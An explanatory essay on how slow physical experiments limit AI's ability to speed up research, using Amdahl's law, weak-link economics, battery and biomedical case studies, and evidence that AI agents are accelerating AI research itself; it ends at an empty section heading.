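# How physical experiments and robotics limit the automation of research

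## The research cycle and its physical steps

AI systems now do a large part of the research that happens entirely on computers. They write software, analyse data, read the literature and prove theorems. But research in chemistry, biology, materials science and robotics also requires making, growing or moving something and then measuring it. How much AI can speed up those fields depends on how much research time this physical work takes and whether AI can shorten it.

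Scientists in these fields work in research cycles. In each cycle, a researcher chooses an experiment, sets it up, runs it, measures the result and learns from it. In *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, for example, Coley (2026) describes the search for new molecules as repeatedly designing candidates, evaluating them in the laboratory and learning from the results. A physical step is any part of the cycle in which a person or a machine has to handle, change or measure matter. The rest of the cycle is thinking, done by a person or a computer.

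### One cycle with a new battery material

Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, documented their search for a solid battery electrolyte from start to finish. The electrolyte is the part of a battery that carries charged atoms, called ions, between the two electrodes. In ordinary lithium-ion batteries it is a liquid, which can leak or catch fire.

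In *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used computers to select materials from 32.6 million candidate crystals, which they generated by swapping elements in and out of known structures. AI models discarded the crystals unlikely to be stable, leaving about 590,000. The researchers then filtered these using quick AI predictions of electrical properties, followed by slower physics calculations, and finally practical criteria like cost, softness and density. Twenty-three candidates remained, 18 of them with compositions that nobody had reported before. The whole selection took under 80 hours on about a thousand cloud machines.

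The work then moved to a laboratory bench. For each compound, the chemists weighed out the salts, ground them together by hand with a mortar and pestle, pressed the powder into a pellet and sealed the pellet in an evacuated quartz tube. They heated the tube in a furnace for most of an hour, held it at 450 to 550 °C for five more hours, and then had to let it cool. They ground up the product and X-rayed it to see which crystal they had made. To find out how well it conducts ions, they pressed more of the powder between steel electrodes and took readings at a series of temperatures, waiting two hours before each one. They did most of the handling in a sealed box full of argon, because moisture spoils these salts. Some moisture still reached the samples on the way to the X-ray machine and blurred the measurements.

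The last step, learning, again consists of thinking. The team had tried four compounds, and three of the attempts yielded the same lithium crystal, which chemists already knew. Only the fourth, which mixes sodium with lithium, matched the predicted structure. So Chen and colleagues made a series with different proportions of sodium and lithium, in effect starting a second cycle.

Science News' *Artificial intelligence helped scientists create a new type of battery* reports that going from synthesis to a working battery took about six months. PNNL (2024) put it at under nine months from receiving the candidates, and added that the compound still needed work to compete with published benchmarks. That is quick for the field. In Freethink's *Microsoft AI discovers 18 new battery materials in two weeks*, Vijay Murugesan, who heads PNNL's materials science group, describes the old routine as having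 an idea, testing it for two years, and then having to "do that cycle again for a decade". But comparing 80 hours with six months doesn't cleanly separate thinking from physical work, because the 80 hours leave out the time people spent designing the filters, and the six months presumably included a lot of thinking.

The physical steps of research also involve both labour and waiting, and one can take far longer than the other. In *ALBATROSS*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) built a robot that mixes a liquid electrolyte, assembles a small test battery and starts its test in about four minutes. The charging and discharging that follows takes about six days, roughly two thousand times as long, and a faster robot arm would not shorten it. Lee and colleagues therefore name long-term testing as the main bottleneck in evaluating electrolytes.

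### Mathematics, where a computer checks the result

King (2026) points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that mathematicians prove their claims and need no physical experiments. A recent example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

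The next day came the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) The certificate rests on four checks:

- Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent programs had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is the same as the vetted statement.
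- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check on University of Waterloo servers processed all 175,187 files without an error, also by 21 November.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a Quanta Magazine account of months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. Checking the proof took about a day of computing, and no step involved ordering chemicals or waiting for a furnace to cool. Better models and faster computers can speed up every part of the research cycle in a field like this, but could speed up only some of it in the battery project.

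### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a formula for this situation. Amdahl (1967) argued that adding processors to a computer helps less than one might hope, because some of the work has to happen in sequence. His paper contained no equations, but the formula that now carries his name is short. Let p be the share of the total time that some improvement affects, and let s be the factor by which it speeds up that share. Set the original time to 1. The untouched part still takes 1 − p, and the improved part takes p/s, so

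speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, p/s can only fall towards zero. The speed-up therefore never exceeds 1/(1 − p).

If a 30-day research cycle consists of 12 days of thinking and 18 days of physical work, the share p that AI can speed up by thinking faster is 12/30 = 0.4.

| Change to the cycle | Thinking (days) | Physical work (days) | Total (days) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
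| None | 12 | 18 | 30 | 1 |
| Thinking 10 times faster | 1.2 | 18 | 19.2 | 1.56 |
| Thinking infinitely fast | 0 | 18 | 18 | 1.67 |
| Thinking infinitely fast, physical work twice as fast | 0 | 9 | 9 | 3.33 |

Most of the time saved by faster thinking comes from the first tenfold speedup. Making thinking instantaneous would save only another 1.2 days, and any further savings would have to come from the physical steps.

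The possible speed-up therefore depends heavily on p, and estimates of p are rough. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could address 90% of what holds back pure mathematics, which would allow a tenfold speed-up. For commercial aviation, which needs prototypes, test programmes and regulatory approval, Duraisamy's guess is 30%, which would allow a speed-up of at most about 1.4 times. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and generating hypotheses take up 5% of the time in a biomedical project. Doing both 100 times faster would then save less than 5% of the project's time.

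In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led. The projects averaged 72 months, and 73% of that time went to cognitive tasks.

Much of the disagreement is about which tasks count as cognitive. Hebenstreit and colleagues divide research into nine tasks and classify only one, carrying out the experiment, as physical. Ethics approval and journal publication therefore count as cognitive, even though a manuscript spends most of the publication process waiting. They cite one finding that peer review takes 17 weeks, and another that a reviewer spends only about six hours per round. An AI that thinks faster does not automatically shorten the wait, so 73% probably overstates what faster thinking alone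 can speed up.

Even when most of a project is cognitive work, speeding up that work soon leaves physical work as most of the remaining time. Hebenstreit and colleagues consider a hypothetical 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of physical work, including three months of biological processes that can't be sped up. Making the cognitive work 100 times faster shortens the project to 12.2 months. If the other nine months of physical work also go 25 times faster, the total falls to 3.6 months, three of which are the biological processes.

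### The assumption behind the law

All of these calculations assume that the steps of the research and their number stay the same while one part gets faster. Duraisamy states this assumption explicitly and allows that the proportions could change once AI crosses some threshold. Much of the dispute about physical bottlenecks is over whether the assumption holds.

A little algebra shows why it matters so much. Suppose a project needs N cycles, one after another, each with c days of thinking and w days of physical work. The total time is

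T = N × (c + w)

The 1.67-fold ceiling assumes that only c falls, while N and w stay the same. Ten of the 30-day cycles take 300 days, or 180 days if thinking is instant. If better-chosen experiments also halve the number of cycles to five, and better methods cut the physical work in each from 18 days to six, the project takes 30 days, a tenfold speed-up. Amdahl's formula still holds for the remaining physical work, but the original 60% share no longer gives the right ceiling.

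There is some evidence that AI can shorten physical testing. In *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) predicted how many charge and discharge cycles 123 large battery cells would survive. They estimated that conventional testing would take 1,333 days. Their method takes 33 days because it needs only the first 50 cycles from about half the cells and predicts the rest, with an average error of 7.2%. The predictions also relied on public data from other batteries, which earlier researchers had physically tested until they wore out.

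Computer engineers also disagreed about this assumption. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors, for programs in which 0.4% to 0.8% of the work had to run in sequence. Amdahl's formula would have capped them at roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson's figures were higher because he measured speed on a bigger job. He wrote that a fixed problem size is "virtually never the case", since people usually use a more powerful computer to run a more detailed calculation in the same time.

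Something similar happened in the battery project. According to Science News, sorting 32 million candidates with traditional physics calculations would have taken decades, so in practice nobody would have tried. Faster computation made a far larger search possible, but the chemists still made their samples by hand. The analogy is limited because Gustafson's users wanted the bigger calculation itself, while a bigger search helps a chemist only if it leads to better candidates or fewer rounds of lab work.

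### Autonomous laboratories, robot models and simulators

Three technologies come up again and again in arguments about cutting N and w.

In an autonomous laboratory, also called a self-driving laboratory, machines carry out experiments and software uses the results to choose the next ones. King stresses the software's role in choosing experiments, because a robot that only follows a list of instructions is laboratory automation rather than an autonomous laboratory. Coley calls today's best examples "fenced-in explorers", which are fast and reliable within the range of experiments their builders equipped them for.

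A robot model is an AI model that controls a robot, typically by taking in camera images and an instruction and outputting movements. A general robot model can control different robots on many tasks, including some it was not trained on. Such models are appealing because automating a single procedure can take a lot of custom work. For the battery-testing robot, Lee and colleagues had to design a special gripper and custom racks, and take another robot apart for its components.

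A simulator is a program that predicts what would happen in the physical world, using equations or patterns learned from data. A good enough simulator could replace some experiments, but simulations can be badly wrong. Chen and colleagues' simulation predicted a conductivity for the sodium-lithium compound at room temperature that was more than fifty times higher than what they measured at 100 °C, even though heat should have made the real sample conduct better.

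### The question and two answers

People disagree about how much physical steps will slow down AI-driven research. One view, which resembles an argument in economics, is that these steps will determine how fast research moves, because ideas are getting easier to produce while the bottleneck remains what Coley calls "the hard, tactile work of making and testing new physical matter". The other view is that AI can work around much of the bottleneck by choosing fewer and better experiments, running many at once, predicting the results of slow experiments early, and eventually doing the physical work too, with robots.

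## The case that physical experiments will set the pace

Coley, a chemical engineer at MIT, argues that AI has sped up the design of molecules, but that chemists were always held back by making and testing them, not by a lack of ideas. He calls the distance between a proposed molecule and a tested one the "execution gap". As a graduate student, he wrote algorithms that planned recipes for new molecules and built machines to carry them out. One large project produced a robotic platform that made drug molecules by reactions an AI had designed, though it worked "only within narrow boundaries".

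Coley gives several reasons why the gap is hard to close. Many molecules take months or years to make, and the top-scoring AI designs often disappoint once somebody has made them, so chemists can't skip the test. AI-generated recipes also leave out a lot. Coley compares them to a classroom exercise in which children tell an imaginary robot how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich and tend to forget steps like opening the jar. Robots also handle some materials badly, such as sticky powders and thick liquids. Proposing molecules a thousand times faster would solve none of these problems. Coley does think engineers could eventually close the gap, and that ordering an experiment might then feel much like ordering a long simulation.

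Blekhman makes a similar case about biomedicine, responding to forecasts like that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. Blekhman argues that an AI that reads papers and suggests hypotheses would shorten almost none of the delays in this research. Cells have to grow in culture, and scientists have to wait their turn for sequencing machines. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and some mouse models of disease are useful only once the animals are old. Experiments fail and scientists repeat them. Researchers also need grants, ethics and biosafety approvals, and legal agreements between universities, and training a scientist to work independently takes years.

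Blekhman's best example is Capable, a San Francisco startup that announced a laboratory able to go from AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform designs drugs with AI. To reach 24 hours, the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed-up came from reorganising the laboratory, not from the AI.

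But the example also suggests that money and organisation can remove a lot of the waiting. Blekhman accepts this, and asks funders and universities to work on their own delays. Many of the delays on his list also aren't physical. A university could approve mouse studies faster, for example, even though it can't make the mice age faster. His list is therefore evidence that something other than AI will hold research back, but weaker evidence that physical experiments in particular will.

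### Weak links

Economists have a more general version of the argument. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces it to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber O-ring seals brittle and leaky. Partly inspired by the accident, the economist Michael Kremer built a model of production in which one bad part can ruin the whole product. Economists call inputs complements when each makes the others more valuable. If inputs are strong complements, the scarcest one, the weak link, limits output no matter how plentiful the others become.

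A small formula shows how this could work in research. Let C be the amount of thinking and L the amount of physical work, with both starting at 1. Research output is

Y = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/L)

| Thinking (C) | Physical work (L) | Output (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 |

As C grows, 0.5/C approaches zero and Y approaches 2L. Unlimited thinking therefore only doubles output, and any further gain has to come from more physical work. This is Amdahl's law again, with half the original time going to each kind of work.

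Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses a broader formula of the same family. For two equally important inputs it reads

Y = (0.5 C^θ + 0.5 L^θ)^(1/θ)

The number θ (theta) describes how easily one input can replace the other. At θ = 1 the formula is an ordinary average, and unlimited thinking gives unlimited output. At θ = −1 it becomes the formula in the table. For any negative θ, output can't rise above 2^(−1/θ) if L stays at 1. That limit is 4 at θ = −0.5, 2 at θ = −1 and about 1.4 at θ = −2.

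Jones also allows a laboratory to move its budget around, which makes the limit less severe. If the laboratory in the table spends equally on thinking and physical work, and thinking then becomes free, it can put the savings into physical work. This doubles L, so output rises fourfold instead of twofold.

About a third of research and development spending goes on things other than labour, such as computers, instruments, buildings and materials. Jones calculates that, at θ = −1, research would go 2.25 times faster if all of these became infinitely productive, and 1.44 times faster if AI could do only half of what that money pays for.

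Bigger gains require AI to take over work that people do now. Jones finds that at θ = −1, research can't speed up tenfold until AI takes over about half of human research tasks, no matter how intelligent the AI is. If it takes over 90% of those tasks, the maximum speedup rises to 225 times, although that figure also assumes infinitely productive instruments. He expects enormous gains to be possible in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is cognitive, and perhaps only modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

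So a lot depends on θ. Jones cites his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and put θ at about −1 in the median field. But that study compared teams made up of different people. It did not measure the case that matters here, in which a laboratory gets much more thinking and no more physical work.

The other evidence is historical and mostly concerns computers. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones observes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti (2026) add in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the share of US business income paid to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. One would expect this if computing can't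 easily replace the other things businesses need.

Weak links could still allow very fast growth. Jones and Tonetti simulate a future in which AI makes the whole economy improve like the computer industry, and growth becomes explosive by about 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner and so forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Charles Jones considers.

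The weak link in research also may not be physical. In Charles Jones's own example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Those decisions are cognitive tasks, and AI may take them over. Anyone who argues that physical experiments in particular will be the weak link therefore has to explain why laboratory work would be unusually hard to automate.

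### Skills that nobody wrote down

Physical experiments may set the pace partly because they depend on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people find hard to put into words. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists who work with their hands, in laboratories and in the field. Some make tiny fuel capsules for nuclear fusion experiments, and judge whether a capsule is right partly by how it feels when they handle it with precision tools. A language model can't learn that from text, and Hou and colleagues point out that video wouldn't capture it either. The interviews are better evidence that such skills exist than that AI can't acquire them, since most of the scientists took "AI" to mean chatbots.

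Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, apply the argument to solid battery electrolytes, the kind of material that Microsoft and PNNL were looking for. Experienced chemists know which published recipes tend to leave unwanted crystals in the product, which conductivity readings reflect the shape of the sample more than the material, and which families of compounds several groups have tried and dropped. Journals print very little of this, so a model trained on published papers may give a high rank to a candidate that others have already failed to make.

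Some of this knowledge is merely unpublished. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished records of failed syntheses. The model then beat experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes another partial remedy called agent skills, which are often text files in which scientists explain to an AI agent how to do a task. Both remedies work only for knowledge that somebody can write down. Handling a fuel capsule by feel would probably take a machine with a good sense of touch and a lot of practice.

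An AI learning laboratory work by trial and error would get far fewer trials than one learning mathematics. A program that checks mathematical proofs can return a detailed error message within seconds, as Bisht and colleagues note, while an attempt to synthesise a material can take months and produce a result that someone still has to interpret.

### How replaceable physical work is

Physical experiments will set the pace only if they are slow, better thinking can't replace much physical work, and AI can't greatly increase the amount of physical work that gets done.

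Whether thinking can replace physical work depends on the case. Zhang and colleagues' battery predictions replaced most of a very long testing programme, but nobody has a comparable substitute for watching how an old mouse responds to a drug.

Whether AI can increase the amount of physical work done depends largely on robots. In Jones and Tonetti's model, different tasks are complements, but a machine can completely replace a worker within any one task once it is cheap enough. If robots learn to do the chemists' grinding, weighing and sealing, L is no longer fixed and the ceiling of 2 disappears. The weak-link argument is therefore strongest for the period before robots can do this work, and for processes like ageing that robots cannot speed up.

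The formula in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) also assumes, less obviously, that research productivity is the product of productivity at four stages: finding questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. Making one stage ten times better therefore makes the whole ten times better, even if testing doesn't improve. Slow testing still lowers research productivity in this formula, but it doesn't limit how much better ideas can raise it.

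Which formula is right depends on what AI improves. If AI only supplies more ideas, and each one needs its own experiment, the weak-link formula is closer. If it supplies better ideas, each experiment becomes more valuable, and the multiplicative formula makes more sense. Real research presumably involves some of both.

### Where scientists' time goes

Surveys seldom measure how much of scientists' time physical work takes up, though this would be useful to know. In *Ingen uke er gjennomsnittlig* ("No week is average"), a survey for Statistics Norway, Gunnes and Wendt (2025) found that professors spend 29% of their working time on research and development and another 8% on applying for research money. Research fellows spend 68% on research and development. The survey counts both thinking and laboratory work as research and development.

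Pearson Lab's *Time allocation in neuroscience research* (2016) asked neuroscientists which research activity takes the most time. Data analysis, which is desk work, ranked first among the roughly 95 who answered. This is some evidence against the view that physical work dominates, but the survey is old, small and limited to one field.

Even a better survey of working hours would not show how long researchers wait for experiments to finish. A six-day battery test takes little of anyone's time, but the researchers still have to wait for the result. A neuroscientist could spend most of the week analyzing data while the work with animals determines when the project ends.

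It is also too early to tell from the overall pace of science whether physical experiments are the bottleneck. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, estimate that US workers in life, physical and social science jobs used generative AI in about 10% of their working hours in the second quarter of 2026. That was up from about 4% a year earlier, although the series is volatile and was almost 13% in the first quarter. Slow progress today could therefore simply mean that scientists haven't used AI very much.

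### A queue of untested ideas

Faster thinking can also make the shortage of experimental capacity more visible. Google DeepMind, which builds AI systems that generate hypotheses, expects ideas to become plentiful while testing stays slow, and says that many scientists already struggle to get enough time in experimental facilities. Other fields may come to resemble astronomy and particle physics. Republic of Science's *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* reports that these two fields already have more hypotheses than their instruments can test.

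If a laboratory can test ten ideas a month and its researchers come up with 12, the queue of untested ideas grows by two a month. If AI raises the number of new ideas to 100 a month, the queue grows by 90 a month, and after a year 1,080 extra ideas are waiting, enough to keep the laboratory busy for nine years. If one idea in 20 is right and the laboratory picks at random, it finds one good idea every two months on average, as it did before.

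The extra ideas help only if a person or program can tell which ones are worth testing. If better selection made one in five tested ideas correct, the same ten tests a month would yield two correct ideas, four times as many.

There is a little evidence that AI can do this. Google DeepMind reports that Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, while its Co-Scientist system chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are too few to settle the question, though. In a much larger study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated hypotheses, based on puzzles in their own papers, for qualities like novelty and the chance of being true. But these ratings are opinions,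 and only experiments can show which of the hypotheses are right.

As the queue of ideas grows, laboratories will test a smaller share of them, and the AI's ranking will matter more. A reader commenting on Blekhman's essay suggests checking the ranking more directly by testing two or three low-ranked candidates alongside the top ones over many screens. If the low-ranked candidates succeed just as often, the ranking isn't saving any experiments.

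## The case that AI can work around the physical bottleneck

The forecast that Blekhman was answering comes from an essay that Dario Amodei published in October 2024. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person and runs as millions of copies. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment through a computer and give people instructions. He then lists what would still hold such an AI back:

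- Cells, animals and hardware have their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data can be missing, as it often is in particle physics.
- Some systems are so chaotic that even a very intelligent AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and governments change slowly, and a well-behaved AI would have to respect them.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

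Amodei accepts much of the weak-link argument. He writes that an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. But he thinks AI can, over time, loosen many of the limits on research, for example by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what biologists now learn from live animals.

### Why ten times faster

Amodei argues that biology owes much of its progress to a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, that give scientists new ways to measure or intervene in living things. His examples include CRISPR, which edits genes, and optogenetics, which makes neurons fire when light hits them. He guesses that such discoveries drive more than half of biology's progress, and that AI could make them at least ten times as often. From this he estimates that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

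Amodei has some evidence that these discoveries depend more on ingenuity than on long experiments. The same few researchers often make several, and many came from small projects that nobody expected much from. Some could also have come much earlier. He says biologists knew in the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for gene editing.

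Biologists first noticed the repeated DNA sequences known as CRISPR in 1987, but only showed in 2007, by exposing bacteria to viruses, that the sequences help bacteria resist infection. The experiment wasn't particularly slow, and a cleverer scientist might have thought of it sooner, but someone still had to do it.

Even if AI makes the big discoveries ten times as often, biology as a whole speeds up tenfold only if the rest of the field speeds up as much. Suppose the big discoveries account for half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace. If the two halves add up, progress becomes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 times as fast. If every advance instead needs a discovery and then an equally long period of follow-up work, progress becomes only about 1.8 times as fast, which is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10) by Amdahl's formula. Amodei thinks most other progress follows from the big discoveries, but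 in biology follow-up work usually requires more experiments.

Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in a single year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. Both would be at least 100 times today's pace, but the longer period leaves time for slow experiments that must be done in sequence. If a treatment takes five rounds of experiments and each lasts a year, nobody can finish it in one year, however many laboratories help. In ten years, one laboratory could finish two such treatments one after the other, and thousands of laboratories could work in parallel.

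Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because human failings, institutions and laws will get in the way more than he thinks. Amodei later wrote a follow-up essay on the dangers of AI, which Mowshowitz reviews in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei also warned that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors, and urged AI companies to slow down.

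### Choosing fewer and better experiments

Choosing experiments well can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium. A chemist who tests them one at a time will need about 500 tests on average. But if the compounds don't interfere with each other, the chemist can mix 500 of them and test the mixture. The result shows which half contains the right compound, and repeatedly halving the candidates this way finds it in ten tests, because 2^10 is 1,024.

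If every compound is equally likely to work and each test gives only a yes or a no, no amount of intelligence can get the number of tests much below ten. An AI can do better only if it already knows something, for instance that compounds of a certain shape never work. This is a small version of Amodei's point that researchers have to repeat experiments some "irreducible" number of times to learn what they can't deduce. It also shows that human researchers may run far more experiments than that minimum, though it's hard to say how many more, since real experiments are noisy and chemists already use tricks like mixing compounds.

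Better drugs could also make experiments smaller. Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work, because doctors need a lot of patients to tell a small benefit from chance. A standard rule of thumb is that a trial comparing two groups needs about

n = 16 / d²

patients in each group, where d is the drug's average benefit divided by the typical spread (the standard deviation) between patients. With a small benefit of d = 0.2, each group needs 400 patients. With a large one of d = 0.8, it needs 25.

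Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. By his count, regulators approved them in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. He expects a very effective drug to take about a year from start to finish. A smaller trial is quicker to recruit for, but doctors still have to follow each patient long enough to see whether the drug works, and AI would first have to find drugs that effective.

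### Inventing new instruments and methods

In the puzzle about the compounds, a better instrument would help even a chemist who had already chosen the best tests. If each test had four distinguishable results instead of two, five tests would be enough instead of ten, because 4^5 is also 1,024. Real instruments have improved by far more than that. Amodei notes that the cost of reading and writing genomes has dropped by several orders of magnitude in a couple of decades.

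I find this the most convincing of the routes around the bottleneck.

A new method can shorten the physical step itself for every laboratory that adopts it. But people have to build and debug new instruments, and Amodei cites the time it takes to design microscopes and expensive facilities as one reason not to expect a hundredfold speed-up.

Scientists also need to check new methods against the slow ones they replace. Amodei suggests that research on ageing may need, above all, reliable biomarkers, which are measurements, such as blood tests, that quickly show whether a treatment is slowing ageing. To trust such a test, scientists must know that it predicts how long people stay healthy, which takes decades to observe. They can save some of that time by testing stored blood from people whose later health is already on record. But that wouldn't prove that a new drug that improves the test result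 also lengthens life.

### Directing human workers

AI could also get more physical work done before capable robots exist by directing human workers. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its authors call rough, describes workers wearing cameras and microphones while an AI watches and advises each of them, for instance through an earpiece. The AI would also reorganise whole factories and coordinate large projects. Forethought multiplies three factors to estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold.

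| Factor | Forethought's estimate | A more cautious guess |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.5 |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | 2 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.5 |
| Product | 12, rounded to about 10 | 4.5 |

The factor of 2 for more productive workers comes from studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Forethought assumes that AI advice could bring nearly everyone up to that level, or past it. Advice should help when a worker doesn't know what to do next, but it would help less with strength, dexterity or the feel for a fuel capsule that scientists described to Hou and colleagues. The measured gap may also be too large, because some of the best workers in any one study may just have had a good month.

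Forethought's factor of 3 for better-run organisations reflects the gap between top firms and average ones. Top firms may also have better machines, charge higher prices or hire better workers, and an AI manager can't copy all of that. If they do hire better workers, multiplying this factor by the first one counts the same advantage twice. However, Capable's 24-hour drug tests suggest that reorganising a laboratory can save a lot of time.

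The last doubling assumes that office workers whom AI has replaced take up manual work. This would require as many willing recruits as there are manual workers now, and they would need training and equipment. If the amount of equipment stayed the same, doubling the workforce would raise output by only about 50%, according to a common economic formula in which output grows with labour to the power of 0.6. A crowded laboratory with one X-ray machine might gain even less.

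The cautious guesses in the table are only illustrations, but even 4.5 times as much physical work would raise the weak-link ceiling, which is twice the amount of physical work, from 2 to 9. Forethought's tenfold gain would raise it to 20. These gains apply only to the labour part of physical work, so Lee and colleagues' battery test would still take six days.

### The software-first argument

Most of these routes assume AI that is better than today's. According to the software-first argument, such AI could arrive before robots matter much, because AI researchers do most of their work on computers, where they write code, train models and study the results. If AI takes over this work, it can help build a better AI, which can help build a better one still, a process called recursive self-improvement. The resulting AI could then work on chemistry, biology and robot design.

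Forethought gives several reasons to expect AI to automate digital work before physical work. Companies can train AI on far more records of office work than of physical work, and digital tasks involve fewer practical problems. Once a company has trained a good model, it can run millions of copies, while building millions of robots would take years. Forethought also estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, compared with every one to four years for robots.

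By autumn 2026 there was some evidence to test the argument. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the work that the company's researchers hand to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the main results. In October the agents completed, without any help, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

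If all of OpenAI's research consisted of such tasks, and people did the remaining 54% at their old speed, research would go at most about 1.85 times as fast (1/0.54). The real effect could be smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and have to check the results. It could be larger if the agents save time on tasks they don't finish. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

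The agents are also much better at some jobs than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models. Researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas that they discussed behind one recent model, GPT-6 Astra. But for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights.

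Google DeepMind was more sceptical about its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it with people still involved. Amdahl's law would predict this if those parts take up only a modest share of the research cycle.

Weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed after the October report, since Google released several models that autumn. But an interview about a company's progress is weaker evidence than a formal assessment.

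An outside study of Anthropic comes closer to measuring the speed of research itself. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining the company's data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing for another year.

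The estimate is fragile, however. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The estimate also depends on benchmarks with well-defined tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

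AI has probably sped up AI research at Anthropic without robots, as the software-first argument predicts. It is much less clear how far this will go. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But a doubling of speed could be either the start of a much larger acceleration or a one-time gain from automating the easier tasks.

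### Chips and data centres

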